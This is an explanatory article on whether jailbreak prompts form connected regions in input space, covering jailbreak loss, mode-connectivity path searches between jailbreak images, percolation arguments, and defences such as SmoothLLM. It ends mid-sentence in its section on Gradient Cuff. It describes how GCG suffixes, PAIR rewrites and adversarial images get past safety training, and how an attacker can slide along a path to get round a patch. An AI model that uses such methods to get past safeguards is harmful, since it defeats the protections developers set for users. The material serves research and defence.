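# The geometry of jailbreak prompts: isolated points or connected regions, and what that means for defence

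## What it means for jailbreaks to be connected

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained AI model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Some people get past these safeguards by presenting the request as part of a role-play. Others append a string of odd-looking characters that a computer search has found, or attach a picture whose pixels they have altered too slightly for the eye to notice.

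Most research treats each jailbreak as a single item that works or fails. A smaller body of work examines how successful jailbreaks are positioned relative to each other. They may be scattered points, so that blocking one removes only that one, or they may belong to larger connected regions, in which case an attacker whose prompt has stopped working can change it slightly to get one that works.

Jailbreaks remain a problem, though some models take much more time or money to break than others. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, though for some models its experts needed more and more time to find them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reported that its automated toolkit broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro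 for under 300 dollars each. The toolkit did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either in this way, if one existed, would cost more than 14,000 dollars. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) noted in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that by early August 2026, a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

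### Jailbreak loss and the attack region

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal definition of a jailbreak attack in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would refuse, transforms it into a new prompt and sends that prompt to the model. A judge, often another language model, then decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge passes. Xu and colleagues note that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the attacks are neighbours.

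A yes-or-no verdict also gives a search nothing to follow, because a prompt that almost worked and a prompt that never came close get the same mark. Attackers who can read the model's probabilities therefore use a graded measure, the jailbreak loss. They fix a harmful answer $y_h$ in advance, compute how probable the model makes that answer given the input $x$, and take the negative logarithm:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y_h \mid x)$$

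A low loss means the harmful answer is likely. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for images that accompany a text question. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an automated search adds to a question to turn a refusal into an answer. For text, the losses of the answer's tokens add up, so an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a loss of 2.1 and a probability of only 12%.

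The loss is an imperfect measure of whether a jailbreak succeeds. A model may give the harmful content in different words from the chosen answer, so the loss stays high even though the attack worked. It may also begin with the chosen words and then produce nothing useful. Du and colleagues use this mismatch for defence by training the model so that the attacker's search is drawn to suffixes that still produce harmless responses.

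Now picture every possible input as a place on a map, with its jailbreak loss as the height of the ground. This is the loss landscape. An attacker's search walks downhill. Choose a threshold $\tau$, and the attack region is all the ground at or below it:

$$R_\tau = \{x : L(x) \le \tau\}$$

Some researchers use a judge's harm score instead of the loss, so the attack region is everything above the threshold rather than below it, as in *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026).

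A path from input $a$ to input $b$ is a continuous function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)=a$ and $\varphi(1)=b$. The attack region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it. The whole space of prompts may well be connected, as Bhatt and colleagues assume, while the attack region within it is split into many separate pieces. A barrier is a rise in loss along a path between two successful attacks. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) measure it both as the peak loss on the path and as the gap between that peak and the higher of the two endpoint losses.

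A barrier on one path proves little, since another route may avoid it. The path that matters is the one with the lowest peak, which Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, write as

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p \,:\, a \to b}\ \max_{x \in p} L(x)$$

If the peak of $p^*$ is no higher than $\tau$, then $a$ and $b$ lie in the same piece of the region. Nobody can compute $p^*$ exactly in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, but any path that stays at or below $\tau$ is enough to prove that two attacks are connected. Failing to find such a path doesn't prove that they are separate. Draxler and colleagues note that if the path from $a$ to $b$ and the path from $b$ to $c$ both stay low, so does the route from $a$ to $c$ through $b$. A researcher can therefore show that a hundred attacks are connected by finding a low path from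 one of them to each of the other ninety-nine.

Whether the region of jailbreak prompts is connected depends on the threshold $\tau$. As $\tau$ rises, the region grows and separate pieces merge. At a high enough $\tau$, the region is the entire space, so it is trivially connected.

### What counts as near

"Near" and "path" have different meanings in the four spaces where researchers look for structure.

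**Pixels and embeddings.** An image is a list of numbers, each of which can change by a very small amount, so the space of images is effectively continuous. Zhang and colleagues keep each attack image $x'$ near an original $x$ by limiting the change in any pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Text also becomes continuous inside the model, which turns each token into a long vector of numbers called its embedding. Researchers compare embeddings by straight-line distance or by angle. There are endless vectors between the embeddings of two words that belong to no word, so nobody can type a path through them.

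**Token strings.** The text people type is made of discrete tokens, with no values in between. Du and colleagues put the number of possible 20-token suffixes above $10^{100}$, for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. A common measure of distance between two strings of equal length is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. A path is then a chain of edits, and whether two suffixes are connected depends on how many tokens each edit may change. They are connected by single-token steps if an attacker can turn one into the other by changing one token at a time, with a working jailbreak at every step. Each 20-token suffix has about two million neighbours at distance one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a suffix $k$-unstable if it fails exactly when $k$ or more of its characters change. With $k=1$, the suffix is an isolated point.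 The definition is an idealisation, because taken literally it rules out any other working suffix of the same length that differs in $k$ or more characters.

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called its activations, and these vectors can serve as coordinates for the prompt. *SALLIE* (2026), a jailbreak detector, uses the vector at the last token and scores a prompt by its closest neighbours. *TERM* (2026), a defence method, uses the change that the model's twelfth block makes to the vector, averaged over up to eight steps of the answer. Two prompts may be close under one of these measures and far apart under the other.

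*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) places prompts in a behaviour space, a map with two axes. One axis is how indirect the request is, and the other is how much authority the prompt claims. A language model scores both from 0 to 1, and prompts that share no words can land on the same spot. A basin is a contiguous patch of the map where harm scores exceed 0.5. Munshi and colleagues state that continuity here refers to these coordinates, not the number of tokens that differ between prompts.

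A result about connectedness in one of these spaces seldom carries over to another. One exception is that a connected region of attack images gives a connected region of activations, because a layer's activations at the end of a prompt are a continuous function of the prompt's pixels, and continuous functions map connected sets to connected sets. The converse fails because two separate regions of images can produce overlapping activations. Behaviour space has no such guarantee in either direction, since the scoring model need not give similar prompts similar scores.

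### Mode connectivity: from weights to inputs

The standard method for finding low paths comes from a different problem, in which the data stay fixed and the model moves. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, and training looks for weights with low loss. Two training runs from different random starts end at different solutions, or modes. Researchers had long pictured these as the bottoms of separate valleys, because the loss is high on the straight line between them. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues and, independently, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), showed that bent paths of low loss join them. The procedure of Garipov and colleagues runs as follows:

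1. Train the same network twice, which gives two sets of weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.
2. Measure the loss at points along the straight line $(1-t)w_1 + t w_2$, for $t$ between 0 and 1.
3. Replace the line by a curve with one adjustable control point $\theta$, for instance a quadratic Bézier curve:

$$\varphi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2$$

4. Pick a random $t$, compute the loss at $\varphi_\theta(t)$, and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeat until the average loss along the curve, $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\,L(\varphi_\theta(t))$, stops falling.
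5. Measure the loss along the finished curve.

The endpoints stay fixed. The control point $\theta$ pulls the curve towards itself, so the middle of the curve lies halfway between $\theta$ and the middle of the straight line between the endpoints. Training lowers the average loss along the curve, but a short, high spike can remain. Draxler and colleagues targeted the peak more directly. They placed a chain of points between the two solutions, moved each point downhill at right angles to the chain, and added new points wherever a bump in the loss remained.

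Garipov and colleagues tested VGG-16, an image classifier, on a task with ten categories. The test error was 90% at the centre of the straight line, the same as random guessing, but stayed nearly constant along their trained curves. Two runs with the same endpoints produced different curves, with bends 29.6 units apart when the endpoints were 50 apart.

Whether two solutions count as connected depends on the loss threshold, as figures from Draxler and colleagues show. For one deep network, the training loss was 0.0008 at the solutions and 0.0046 at the highest point of the paths between them. That rise is nearly sixfold, but tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3. They conjectured that all weights with a loss below a certain low value form a single connected region. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) makes the same conjecture for a network that learns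 addition modulo 97, after ten repeated path searches in which the loss stayed below about 0.0015. Because such searches only test pairs of solutions that training reached, they would not detect a separate low-loss region that training never enters.

Later work returned to straight-line paths. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) distinguishes mode connectivity, which allows any continuous path, from linear mode connectivity, which requires low loss along the straight line and usually needs either a shared early stretch of training or a realignment of the weights. Realignment works because networks have symmetries. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these and richer symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* to find straight lines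 with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 language models. Li (2026) extended the approach to larger language models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* and also reached near-zero barriers.

Symmetry is thus one known cause of connectivity among weights, but it does not obviously apply to inputs. In a fixed model, there is no equivalent way to swap the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt without changing the output. Vrabel and colleagues, who extended mode connectivity to the inputs of image classifiers, conjecture a more general cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Zhang and colleagues have since trained Bézier curves between jailbreak images and found low-loss paths. So the method can be applied to inputs, but the results on weights are not evidence about prompts.

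### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to see the method at work. Let an input be a point $(x,y)$ and let its jailbreak loss be

$$L(x,y) = (x^2+y^2-1)^2$$

The loss is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive everywhere else, so $A=(-1,0)$ and $B=(1,0)$ are both perfect attacks. The straight line between them passes through the origin, where the loss is 1. A Bézier curve from $A$ to $B$ with a control point at $(0,2)$ instead follows the points $(2t-1,\ 4t(1-t))$.

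| $t$ | Point on the line | Loss | Point on the curve | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.56 | (−0.5, 0.75) | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 0.75 | (0.5, 0) | 0.56 | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.035 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The highest loss anywhere on this curve is 0.0625. Training does slightly better. Start the control point just above the origin, and repeated downhill steps carry it to about $(0,\,2.12)$. The average loss falls from 0.53 on the line to 0.019, and the peak from 1 to 0.049. (A start exactly at the origin would get stuck, because there the slope has no upward part.)

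With a threshold of 0.1, the attack region is a ring between the radii 0.83 and 1.15, and the curve stays inside it. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 thins the ring to between 0.95 and 1.05. The ring is still connected because it contains the whole circle of radius 1. But every quadratic Bézier curve from $A$ to $B$ has a peak of at least about 0.043, so it leaves the ring. Two such curves joined end to end could link $A$ and $B$ without leaving it. A researcher who tried only single curves would wrongly report two isolated attacks.

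### Connectedness, volume, dimension and flatness

Whether a region is connected does not depend on its size. In the example, the attack region at a threshold of zero is just the circle itself, which is connected even though it has no area. Two separate discs of radius 0.5 are not connected, although their combined area of 1.57 is two and a half times that of the ring at threshold 0.01. A larger attack region makes a random guess more likely to hit a jailbreak. If the region is connected, an attacker who already has one jailbreak can change it gradually into others, with every version along the way still working.

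Dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move and remain inside the region. A circle and a Bézier curve each have one, so a successful path search establishes a single direction of free movement and doesn't show whether there are others. Volume depends heavily on dimension. Halving a region's width in every direction leaves a quarter of its area in two dimensions, but less than one part in $10^{30}$ of its volume in 100 dimensions. The same effect appears in a bound by Bhatt and colleagues, who prove that the band of inputs within $\delta$ below their safety threshold has volume at least $V_n(\delta/4\lambda)^n$. Here $n$ is the dimension, $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the harm score can change. The bound is always positive, but for large $n$ it can be too small to matter.

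Flatness describes how slowly the loss rises around a point. At $B$, a step of 0.1 away from the origin raises the loss to 0.044, while a step of 0.1 at right angles to that raises it to only 0.0001. Multiplying the whole loss function by 100 leaves the circle of perfect attacks unchanged, but the outward step then raises the loss to 4.4. A jailbreak where the loss rises this steeply would fail after a little image compression or a retyped character, even if an unbroken path connected it to other jailbreaks far away.

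Research on neural network weights shows that, in practice, a low-loss region can connect networks even when loss rises in most other directions. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks branched off from one training run. After a certain stage of training, random blends of their weights performed better than the networks themselves, while random perturbations almost always performed worse. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) accordingly treats flatness as a separate aim from low average loss when training a path.

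All of these properties depend on which loss is measured. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a path between an ordinary image classifier and one hardened against manipulated images. Along that path, the loss on manipulated images had a barrier but the ordinary loss did not. Likewise, attacks that are connected under the loss for one harmful answer may not be connected under the loss for another.

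### What a patch removes

Developers respond to a known jailbreak with a patch, such as a filter rule, an update to a classifier or further training. A patch removes a single point if it matches one exact string, and a neighbourhood if it also catches close paraphrases. In the example, blocking everything within 0.2 of the point $(0,1)$ removes about 6% of the ring at threshold 0.01, and the attacker can still get from $A$ to $B$ round the other side. Blocking a second disc at $(0,-1)$ disconnects the region, but both halves remain full of working attacks. Splitting a region is much easier than emptying it, which for this ring would take seventeen such discs.

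Developers and outside testers disagree about how much a patch blocks in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right tool for jailbreaks because, in Google's view, fixes need long-term work across disciplines. They answer that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Such a class might be a small neighbourhood of near-copies or a region that stretches far from the reported prompt. To find out whether a patch has blocked a single prompt, its near-copies or a wider region, a tester has to attack the patched model again, starting close to the blocked prompt and working outwards.

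## The case that attacks form connected regions

If successful attacks form connected regions, a tester who starts from a blocked attack and works outwards should keep finding others that succeed. The most direct evidence comes from images, where researchers can follow a path in small steps and measure the loss along it. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Their counterpart to the attack region is the decision region, the set of inputs that the network gives a particular label. An experiment from October 2026 applies the same method to jailbreak images for a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts pictures as well as text.

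### Paths between images with the same label

A change that people barely notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a revolver "golf ball". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image. One possible explanation for these errors was that a classifier's decision regions are split into many small pieces, with adversarial images in separate pieces of their own.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested this on CaffeNet, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their algorithm joins two images that have the same label:

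1. Average the two images pixel by pixel, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them.
2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, shift it by the smallest change that restores the right one.
3. Check sample points along the two straight segments that link the midpoint to the endpoints.
4. If any point has the wrong label, repeat the procedure on each segment.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarial image made from a different category, and a photograph and an altered image of pure noise. It found a path between the two images every time. In the sampled cases, then, an adversarial image classified as a golf ball lies in the same connected region as photographs of real golf balls. With no failures in 1,000 random pairs, the failure rate for each kind is below about 0.3%, with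 95% confidence. The researchers can't rule out small separate regions that this way of choosing images never reaches.

The paths were also nearly straight. The straight line between two photographs with the same label stayed inside the region about 80% of the time. Random blends of five or more photographs usually fell outside, so the regions, though connected, are not convex.

Fawzi and colleagues offer a reason why straight lines do so well. In a small classifier for 32-by-32-pixel pictures, they identified 200 directions, out of 3,072, in which the network is especially sensitive to change. The part of a change that lay along those directions had 64% of the change's full length for adversarial changes, 25% for random noise, and only 10% for the difference between two photographs. A straight line from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the sensitive directions.

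Later studies found similar results on a smaller scale. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell ships from planes using 200 numbers per image instead of raw pixels. They found that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships stayed in the "ship" region, and that chains of such lines joined every pair. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, also found paths between same-class inputs in all the cases they studied.

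### From paths to surfaces

A path between two images shows that they lie in the same piece of a region, but that piece may have a hole, like the ring in the worked example. In the ring, the route over the top cannot slide onto the route under the bottom without crossing the hole. Mathematicians call a connected region simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

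Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in decision regions by trying to fill loops with surfaces. They joined four images with the same label in a loop, using the path method of Fawzi and colleagues. Then they stretched a surface across the loop, starting with blends of the four images, and checked the label at a grid of points. Where a patch of the surface failed, they split it into four, moved any new corner with the wrong label back into the region, and tried again, up to 14 levels of splitting. A patch passed if every grid point had the right label, or, without a grid check, if its four corners had the right label and lay within half a grey level of each other on a 0 to 255 scale, averaged over the image.

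They tested 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers and filled all 6,000. No loop needed more than 10 levels. The first simple patch was enough for 6.5% of the loops in one model and 41.5% in another. The average number of patches per surface ranged from about 4,500 to 24,000 across the models.

The procedure had filled every loop, but it might have been unable to detect holes, so Swaminathan and Akgün also ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, the procedure could not fill a loop around it but immediately filled a loop beside it. It also detected a hole of radius 0.5, but it missed holes of radius 0.25 and below and wrongly counted the loops around them as filled. When Swaminathan and Akgün re-examined two finished surfaces at 8,450 points, six points had the wrong label, all of them inside patches that had passed on size alone.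 These results are evidence against sizeable holes on the sampled loops, but tiny ones could remain.

Training seems to make regions easier to cross. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the procedure filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to correct its scores before testing it. This correction changes the regions, which makes the comparison imperfect. The procedure also reached its limit before filling the other 643 loops, so they may not be holes.

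A surface of working attacks would be harder to defend against than a path. Blocking a small region in the middle of a path cuts it in two, whereas on a surface the attacker can go around the blocked region. But Swaminathan and Akgün filled loops of ordinary images in classifiers, not loops of jailbreaks. Their surfaces may also include points with values outside the valid pixel range, which an attacker could not submit as an image.

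### Getting round a barrier

A label is a coarse measure, because an image can keep its label while the network's confidence in it collapses. Vrabel and colleagues used the loss instead. They chose pairs of ImageNet photographs that the classifier GoogLeNet recognised with a loss of about 0.0001 or less, and blended each pair in 1,000 steps. Starting from the blend with the highest loss, which is the top of the barrier, they adjusted the pixels to lower the loss. They moved only at right angles to the line between the two photographs, with a penalty for straying far from the blend. The loss stayed below 0.001 on the two straight segments joining the adjusted image to the photographs. Where a smaller barrier remained, they could repeat the procedure on that segment.

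In Vrabel and colleagues' illustrated example, the largest pixel change at the waypoint was 1 to 5% of the brightest pixel value, so the low path and the high one look almost the same. They note that they found the waypoint much as an attacker finds an adversarial image. This suggests that connectivity may arise partly because models are easy to fool. If a tiny change can give almost any picture the desired label, a path of pictures with that label probably runs close to any line a researcher draws. Attacks on a hardened model might then be harder to connect.

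Adversarial images were harder to connect than photographs. Vrabel and colleagues joined a photograph of a golf ball to an image of a revolver that the network classified as a golf ball. With one waypoint, both segments of the path still had loss barriers well above their threshold, though they report that further rounds remove them. They then measured the loss along straight lines between 5,000 pairs of photographs and 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image with the same label. The peak loss averaged 2.27 for the pairs of photographs, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% for the shared label, and 5.82 for the mixed pairs, which corresponds to 0.3%.

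Some of the photographs had a high loss to begin with, so part of the 2.27 is not a barrier. Measured from the endpoint with the higher loss, the average rise was 1.00 between photographs and 5.19 for the mixed pairs. Vrabel and colleagues suspect that adversarial images lie near the edge of the region because they started out in another category.

They used this difference to build a detector. It computes the loss along the straight line from a new image to a reference photograph with the same predicted label. A simple classifier then uses the shape of that curve and the network's output scores to predict whether the image is adversarial. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best of five other detectors on small pictures in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) and 100 categories (CIFAR-100).

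| Attack method | CIFAR-10: line detector | CIFAR-10: best other | CIFAR-100: line detector | CIFAR-100: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

The line detector performs best against Carlini-Wagner, usually the hardest of these attacks to detect, and against DeepFool on CIFAR-10. Other detectors beat it in every other case. Vrabel and colleagues explain that the versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD in this benchmark push an image away from its true label without aiming at a particular wrong one, which leaves a less distinct barrier. They also warn that an attacker who adapts to the detector might defeat it, which they didn't test. Even so, its results show that an attack can belong to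 a connected region and still be recognisable by its position in that region.

### The percolation conjecture

A low-loss path can connect two inputs even in an untrained network. Vrabel and colleagues took ResNet18, another image classifier, with random weights and generated two inputs that it assigned to the same class with a loss below 0.0005. Two rounds of their procedure produced a path of four straight segments between the inputs, with a loss below 0.001 throughout.

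Their conjecture about high-dimensional space borrows its argument from percolation theory, which began as the study of porous materials. Picture a grid in which each cell is open with probability $p$ and blocked otherwise. In two dimensions, the open cells form separate clusters when $p$ is below about 0.59. Above that value, one giant cluster spans the grid. Cells have more neighbours in higher dimensions, so a much smaller $p$ is enough. Vrabel and colleagues apply this to a network as follows:

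1. Because the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's output can change, one can cut the input space into cubes so small that the output barely varies within each.
2. Label every cube with its approximate output. A chain of touching cubes with the same label then gives a path along which the output hardly changes.
3. Assume that each cube has the desired label with probability $p$, independently of all the others. A matching cube misses the giant cluster only if none of its neighbours links it to that cluster. In $d$ dimensions, the share $P$ of matching cubes that belong to the cluster then satisfies approximately

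$$P = 1 - e^{-pdP}$$

If $pd$ is below 1, the only solution is $P=0$, so there is no giant cluster. With $p = 0.001$, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels ($d = 3{,}072$) gives $P \approx 0.945$. At 224 by 224 pixels ($d = 150{,}528$), the share of matching cubes outside the cluster is below $10^{-65}$.

Vrabel and colleagues call the result a conjecture because the assumption in step 3 is false. Networks give similar outputs for nearby inputs, and step 1 makes the cubes so small that touching cubes must have nearly equal outputs. They expect this correlation to help, because a cube with the right output will tend to have neighbours with the right output too.

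That is plausible near a given cube, but it doesn't ensure that distant clusters connect. Even a smooth function that is flat except for two narrow peaks has two separate high regions, in any number of dimensions. Random networks may never produce such functions, but the proof sketch doesn't rule them out.

The conjecture also covers only networks with random weights. Safety training raises the loss on known attacks, which could in principle split a region. For trained networks, Vrabel and colleagues suggest more loosely that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs. In their tests on ResNet18, the average barrier fell early in training and then levelled off. They ran all their experiments on vision models and note that language models would need a modified method because they take tokens as input.

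### A path between two jailbreak images

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a low-loss path between two jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight vision-language model. They searched twice for an image with a low jailbreak loss, starting from random points near the same picture, and found two different jailbreak images for one harmful question. They then connected these images with a straight line and with a trained Bézier curve, and tested 21 evenly spaced points on each.

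| Path | Highest jailbreak loss | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.26 | 12 of 21 |
| Trained curve | 0.0001 | 21 of 21 |

The probability of the harmful answer falls to a minimum of about 0.5% near the middle of the straight line, but never drops below 99.99% on the curve.

The straight line probably fails because the two images differ only in their adversarial changes, and each set of changes is at half strength at the midpoint. The line runs along the directions to which the model is most sensitive, unlike the line between two photographs. The curve's success is more informative because Zhang and colleagues adjusted only the control point and didn't have to repair the 21 points one by one.

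They conclude that safety alignment "may fail at the region level, rather than at isolated inputs" and that defences should deal with regions too. The argument is strongest when combined with earlier work, which found paths between inputs with the same label in one classifier after another, including paths to adversarial images. A vision-language model that decides whether to answer a question is doing something similar to classification, and the first pair of jailbreak images tested this way was also connected by a path. If a developer blocks one image on that path, the attacker can use the others without a new search.

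Zhang and colleagues suggest that the region exists because models are smooth, meaning that small changes to an input cause only gradual changes inside the model. Smoothness explains why some prompts close to a successful attack also work, but not why the neighbourhoods of two separate attacks should meet.

### How much one path establishes

The measurement covers one pair of endpoints on one model, whereas Fawzi and colleagues used 3,000 pairs. Even if that one pair were drawn at random, a single success would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with only 5% of pairs being connectable.

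Further measurements of this kind are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues mention supplementary analyses of image quality and diversity, but no loss curve for a second pair. The abstract of an earlier account of the method, *Geometry-Driven Diverse and Transferable Visual Attacks on Multimodal LLMs*, also describes jailbreaks as connected regions, but it reports an average attack success rate of 79.62% and no path measurements.

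The larger experiments by Zhang and colleagues provide indirect support. On three open-weight models, their path-based method succeeded on average for 84 to 98% of harmful questions across 13 categories, so it evidently produces working images for many questions. But the success rate doesn't measure the loss between one image and the next. On InternVL3.5-8B, however, the method succeeded for only 9.59% of requests for malware, while a simpler image attack reached 42.33%. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the endpoints or the paths between them failed there.

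Lin, Paren and colleagues tested a second pair of jailbreak images while studying why such images seldom work on other models. In *FORCE* (2025), they attacked LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older vision-language model. For the supplement to the conference version (2026), they took the activations that the two images produce at a given layer and blended them along a straight line. Every blend in the later layers still jailbroke the model, but the blends in the earlier layers failed. *FORCE* describes the regions in the earlier layers as disjoint.

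The test can't establish that the regions are disjoint, because it included no curved paths. The pair from Zhang and colleagues would also have looked disjoint if tested only along a straight line. A blend of two sets of early activations also may not correspond to any picture.

Both endpoints stayed within the pixel limit $\epsilon$ of the same original image, so no pixel could differ between them by more than $2\epsilon$. The path therefore shows a connection only within the neighbourhood of one picture. It is unknown whether an altered photograph of a beach connects to an altered photograph of a kitchen, or whether either connects to a picture that spells out the harmful request in words. Researchers could test this by searching for paths between attack images made from different pictures, though the search would have to drop the limit on pixel change.

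Even a well-established path is only a line, with no width. Lin and colleagues measured how quickly the loss rises around a single jailbreak image. The loss was close to zero at the image itself, but a pixel change of 0.03 in the direction of steepest increase raised it above 0.28, and the attack stopped working. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is about 8 grey levels out of 255, a quarter of what the attack could use. The 0.03 figure describes the worst direction. It also depends on what counts as failure, because at a loss of 0.28 the target phrase, a few words of agreement, still has a probability of 76%.

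Zhang and colleagues state that their path keeps working after resizing, compression, cropping and blur, so the region around it must have some width in those directions. Lin and colleagues searched for the worst direction, but these four changes are not chosen that way. An attacker who follows the path will keep succeeding, but a defender who slightly disturbs every incoming image may push many of the attacks out of the region.

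## The case that attacks are scattered and fragile

Lin and colleagues broke a jailbreak image with a small change in the direction most damaging to the jailbreak. Many text jailbreaks are even more fragile and break after a few random changes. A jailbreak deep inside a large attack region would survive most small changes, whereas an isolated point would fail after almost any change. Researchers have perturbed the characters of known attacks, their embeddings and the target model's weights, and each method stopped many of the attacks. On this view, attacks are scattered points, and a defender can stop most of them by slightly changing each incoming prompt.

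### Changes to characters

The best-known automated search for adversarial suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which replaces tokens one at a time to lower the jailbreak loss. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) report that GCG suffixes worked for 98% of harmful requests on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open-weight models. Changing a random 10% of the characters in each suffix, or about ten, reduced the reported success rates to below 1%.

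Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes use of this fragility:

1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming prompt and change a random $q$ percent of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and check each response for harmful content.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the responses that agree with it.

With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both models. The defence makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of physical common sense dropped from 77.4% to 71.9%.

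The vote magnifies whatever happens to a single copy. If each copy fails as a jailbreak with probability $\alpha$, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{i \le N/2} \frac{N!}{i!\,(N-i)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{i}\,\alpha^{N-i}$$

Here $i$ is the number of copies that still work as jailbreaks. With 20 copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defence succeeds 99.9% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it succeeds only 24% of the time, so the vote helps the attacker. In geometric terms, SmoothLLM estimates how much of a prompt's neighbourhood lies inside the attack region and lets the attack through if that share is above half.

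To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that suffixes are $k$-unstable, which would put each one in a small patch of its own. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of the same two models and found that it rarely holds. The success rate declines gradually as more characters change, and it levels off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with $k$ characters swapped at random, they fitted the curve

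$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The curve gives 31% with no changes, 21% after one, 4% after six and 2% after ten. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest this is because a suffix depends on a few critical characters, while changes to the others have little effect. If so, the fitted rate of decline means that each random change has about a 31% chance of hitting a critical character.

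Attacks that work through their meaning are less fragile. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another model accepts it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate declines more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. Ji, Hou and colleagues concluded in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* that no existing defence resisted such attacks without losing too much ordinary performance. They proposed voting over copies of the prompt that are reworded but keep its meaning, instead of copies with random characters changed. Extreme fragility to typing errors is therefore mainly a property of GCG suffixes rather than of jailbreaks in general.

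### Changes to embeddings

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, disturbed prompts inside the model, by shifting their embeddings. They measured what they call the refusal loss,

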